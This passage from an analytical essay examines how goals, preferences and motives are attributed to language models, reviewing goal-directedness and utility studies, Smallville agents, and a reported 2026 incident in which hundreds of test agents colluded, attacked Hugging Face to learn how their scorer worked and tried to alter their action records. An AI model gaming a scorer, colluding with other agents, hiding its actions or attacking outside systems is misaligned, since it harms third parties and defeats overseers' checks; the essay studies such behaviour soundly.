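| Represented target: an inner state that stands for an outcome and steers the system towards it | Unknown | Find the state, alter it and see whether the behaviour changes |
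| Behavioural pattern: an outcome that the system brings about by different routes | Apparently, passing the tests | Change the circumstances and see which outcome stays the same |

The agent's behaviour here fits the training objective but conflicts with the instruction. Behaviour can also depart from the training objective. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program trained on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the program often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

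The example doesn't show whether the coding agent has a represented target. The agent may contain a state that represents the tests passing and guides what it does, or it may only have learned a habit, such as editing whichever file an error message mentions. To tell these apart, we could give it a case where editing that file would not make the tests pass.

### Wishful names and thermostats

AI researchers already disagreed about this vocabulary in the 1970s. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott complained that programmers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts did. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, or a data structure GOAL, has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested calling the procedure G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. He thought that the General Problem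 Solver, an early program that solved puzzles, should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), John McCarthy allowed a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal, that the room should be all right. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a mental state to a machine if this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He knew that we can understand thermostats without ascribing mental states to them, but he thought simple cases were a good place to work out what such ascriptions mean.

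These views are compatible, since McDermott objected to mental words that programmers apply before they have any evidence, and McCarthy wanted the use of such words to be justified. The thermostat is too simple to show which sense of "goal" matters, because its dial setting is both the householder's instruction and the target that steers the device, and the room's temperature follows it. In language models, the instruction, the target and the outcome can differ, and recent experiments have measured some of them separately.

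### How hard a model tries

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied how models pursue instructions. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

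A model that does everything it can scores 1, even if it can't do much, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of typically about 10%. To estimate how well it could measure, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. To take invented figures, if a model could build a 17 cm tower with its measuring ability but builds one of 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over the random average out of a possible 2 cm, and scores 0.75.

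Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them. None was fully goal-directed on every task, and all took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to reach its estimated ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

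A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues point this out and say that they assessed only the goal stated in the prompt. Similarly, someone who measures a shelf only once because she wants to get home still has goals. Good habits could produce the same tower without a represented target, so a high score doesn't show that the model has one.

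*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes that look for information about the goal in its activations. Changing the task without making it harder did not disrupt the agent's behaviour, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals did affect it. As with the Othello model's representation of the board, we would also need to know whether altering the information about the goal changes what the agent does.

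### Whether a model has preferences

Models might also have goals that nobody gave them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such goals by repeatedly asking 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The study used descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". It presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

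They then fitted a utility to each outcome, which varies randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ. According to this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, this is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as x's average pulls ahead.

The formula fitted larger models better. For the largest ones, less than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. Some results were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

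Critics have questioned whether a model has just one set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four subjects. In one subject, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should kill. gpt-oss-20b chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured killing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may combine several preference orderings, each of which is consistent. If a model used the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The same kind of cycle can occur when a committee votes.

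Their statistical test is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues than it may seem, because it assumes that the random variation is the same for every item. Under that assumption, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. But the formula in *Utility Engineering* lets the variation differ between outcomes. Suppose that A and B have fixed utilities of 2 and 1, and that C's utility varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The model will then always choose A over B, but it will choose B over C only 63% of the time and A over C only 75% of the time. It would fail the test even though it has a single ordering. A true cycle, like the one with the athlete, would be stronger evidence against a single ordering, because neither model of choice allows it.

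It is also unclear whether the several orderings have anything to do with values. Two of the four subjects were factual, and one of these was which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The best account of DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about isotopes used roughly four orderings. Half-lives are a matter of fact, so this is not evidence that the model has four systems of values. It may just have several unreliable ways of guessing. Chawla and colleagues say in a footnote that by "preferences" they mean only that a model behaves *as if* it had them.

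Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect anything besides their choices between outcomes. Using the same method with seven newer models, they also found consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of further choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompts said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other language models judged the work without knowing which kind of outcome the prompt had offered.

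| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do well against not urging it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling it "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models did better work when the prompt urged them to, but not detectably better when the outcome at stake was one they had said they preferred. They did worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore the story, even if they had no reason to believe in the sponsor. They may have done worse because their training discourages helping with harmful projects.

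Mazeika and colleagues had also tested for a link with behaviour. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models' answers matched their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still stated preferences. If someone says she would love to see a charity succeed but works no harder when her work would help it, we begin to doubt that she wants it very much. So far, the rankings are good evidence of a pattern in the answers models give when asked to choose, but poor evidence of desires in the ordinary sense.

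### Agents with many desires and chatbots with one

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a stronger case for desires in AI by considering language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file of sentences recording its history, its goals and what it has seen, and a language model uses the most relevant sentences to plan the inhabitant's day. One inhabitant, whose file included a plan to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like, and changed its plans to suit them.

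The argument applies several theories of desire to this agent:

1. On Robert Stalnaker's dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent was disposed to act in ways that would produce a party.
2. On interpretivist theories, to have a desire is to be well interpreted as having it. Without the goal of a party, it is hard to see what the agent's many conversations had in common.
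3. So on both kinds of theory, the agent wanted to hold a party.

According to some theories, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, so an agent that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely out of duty, without any pleasure, and still want to do what she does.

We can apply McDermott's test to the goals that Smallville's designers wrote into the agent's file. If we removed every label such as "goal" or "desire", the sentence about the party might still lead to the invitations. If we replaced that sentence with one about a funeral, the agent would presumably plan a funeral. The sentence would then be a represented target rather than just a hopeful name. But it would also be an instruction that someone else could rewrite at any time, which is not how we usually think of people's desires.

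Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls ChatGPT "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because he grants chatbots millions of beliefs but only one basic desire. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, where his bride was that day, and which town an admirer of his should visit. The easiest way to predict the answers was to suppose that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and Frankish attributes beliefs to chatbots on that basis. The one basic desire is to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text and has to produce a reply that would be cooperative in a human conversation. On his view, ChatGPT does not want to inform or comfort anyone.

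Frankish argues that, on Dennett's approach, we should ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that informing people would meet. A chess computer has no needs either, but we can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to play chess. Frankish also considers whether chatbots want to predict the next word, since developers trained them to do so. He replies that ascribing this desire would help us predict their answers only if we also ascribed to them very detailed beliefs about sequences of words.

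The chat game account fits Zhou and Ackerman's results well. If a model only wants to give suitable replies, stating a preference when asked is a move in the game, and we shouldn't expect that preference to affect its translations. Urging the model to do well changes what counts as a suitable reply, so it should affect them. But Frankish's argument is about systems that only chat. He says we ascribe more desires to people because what they say is connected with everything else they do. By that standard, an agent that works for days on files and other computers could have more desires than a chatbot, even if both use the same language model.

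*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) extends the approach to free will. List holds that a system has free will if it acts on states like beliefs and desires, has alternative courses of action, and controls what it does, meaning that those states make the difference to its actions. We can judge whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it this way. It does not have to be unpredictable or break the laws of nature, since people don't have to either. He leaves open whether any current system qualifies.

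His condition about control is useful even apart from free will, because a desire that we ascribe only to summarise past behaviour might make no difference to what happens next. In Smallville, we can test whether a desire makes a difference by editing the file. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, the rankings did not make the expected difference. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case, because the agents' goals matter a great deal and nobody could rerun events with different ones.

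### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

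They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the tasks, not by stealing answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found another way to produce the required answers, but they believed that the scorer would check their method and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the explanation relies on a false belief, like that of the woman who carries an umbrella in the sunshine.

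The agents' instructions did not give them this goal and told them to use only the intended method. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so we can't say whether it matched a training objective. METR found a pattern in the agents' behaviour and written reasoning that fits it. The reasoning may also have contained represented targets, as the Smallville file did, because what an agent writes affects what it writes and does next. But agents can also write reasons that have little to do with what causes their behaviour.

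#### What the motive predicts

If METR is right, we would expect the agents to have looked for information about marking even when they already had the answers, and they did. We would also expect them to have tried to hide their cheating from the scorer. METR found many agents that were interested in altering the records of their actions, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the scorer, not people. The agents seemed uninterested in altering the records of their reasoning. This is a little surprising, since a scorer could have read those records too, but some agents apparently thought it wouldn't.

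The motive also lets us predict what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Suppose we had told half of them, truthfully, that the scorer checked only the answer. We would expect that half to submit their answers without attacking Hugging Face. If they had joined the attack as often as the others, METR's explanation would be wrong or would leave out something important. METR could not run such an experiment on the main model involved because it had no access to it. The attack lost momentum on 12 July, after the agents had failed to find anything useful about the scorer, but this is weak evidence for METR's explanation because many agents' runs also ended at about that time.

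A rival explanation is that the agents tended to join in whatever the others were doing. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group before the attack and were still active, more than 90% joined quickly. METR mentions a general inclination to help "peers", and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which wanting to pass their own tests doesn't explain. Other agents put their own result first, including one that abandoned an experiment that might have helped the group because it judged the risk to its task too great. If the rival explanation is right, the agents would also have joined a project that had nothing to do with marking. But the group's main projects were all about marking, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from the records.

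METR's evidence has another weakness. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR found that this model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR says its anecdotes may therefore be too charitable to the agents.

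#### What a mechanistic account would add

Researchers could test for the motive directly by examining the agents' inner workings. They could look for a state that represents the scorer's verdict, alter it, and see whether agents stop looking for information about scoring. They could also check whether the same state was active both in agents that attacked Hugging Face and in agents that only helped others do so.

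The agents' motive matters for preventing similar attacks. If they were moved mainly by the prospect of a passing mark, removing impossible tasks and explaining how marking works would help. If they were moved mainly by requests from other agents, keeping them apart or training them to refuse such requests would help more. An account of the agents' inner workings might also show what they would do when there is no test to pass, which METR's explanation leaves open. But it would not make the motive irrelevant, because a complete list of the activations would be of little use to someone at Hugging Face who wanted to know what the agents were looking for.

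### Choosing the words

In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn against careless talk of motives in research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe, for example, made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been naming the water and then the bird. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no clear theory to test, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

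Their warning applies to some of METR's evidence, such as the agents' excited exclamations when they found each other. It applies less to the claim about the scorer, which is based on the behaviour of hundreds of agents and could turn out to be wrong. The word "scheme" suggests a lasting plan that an agent would pursue elsewhere, and METR did not claim to have found one.

One remedy is to use only technical terms. Researchers already say that a system engages in "specification gaming" or "reward hacking" when it gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But "gaming" and "hacking" would fail McDermott's test, since they also suggest a purpose. A neutral description would be that the agent's actions raised its expected score and did not complete the task. This avoids any claim about what the agent wants, but it is less useful for predicting what the agent will do next. If we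 suppose that the agent is trying to get a high score, we expect it to look for another way of cheating when we block one, but a list of its past actions alone wouldn't lead us to expect this.

Deception is even harder to describe without mental words. Suppose an agent tells a user that it has backed up her files when it hasn't. It may have misread an error message, or it may be trying to stop her from checking. The false statement is the same in both cases, but the first calls for clearer error messages and the second for different training. In "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues therefore define deception in terms of belief and intention. Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the deceiver doesn't believe.

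Under their definition, an agent believes a proposition if, roughly, it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would act differently if it had observed that it was false. This does not require sentences in the head, and it makes claims about belief testable. But the definition can count acceptance as belief, since a barrister who merely accepts that her client is innocent may act in court as though she had observed it. It also makes the judgement that an agent deceived someone more modest than most readers will expect. They may take it to imply guilt or a settled dishonest character, neither of which follows from the definition.

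A 2023 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues uses a weaker definition. It counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without claiming that the system literally has beliefs or goals. This lets researchers study the harm before they settle the philosophical dispute. But the definition relies on the phrase "in pursuit of" to exclude cases such as a broken clock that makes people late every day. The phrase could refer to a training objective, meaning only that training rewarded the false statements. A system could then count as deceptive without any present tendency to adjust what it says to mislead people. Alternatively, the phrase could refer to a pattern of behaviour, in which the system would change its statements whenever the old ones stopped working. That pattern is already much of what Ward and colleagues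 mean by intention.

Mental words add more information in some of these studies than in others. Mazeika and colleagues could have reported how GPT-4o ranked lives in forced choices without calling the ranking a value system, and we would know just as much about its answers. The term "value system" suggests that the ranking will also guide what a model does in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with newer models and found no such effect on the quality of the models' work. METR's word "motivated" is harder to replace, because it connects the agents' search for information with their false belief about the scorer and implies that correcting the belief would have stopped the search.
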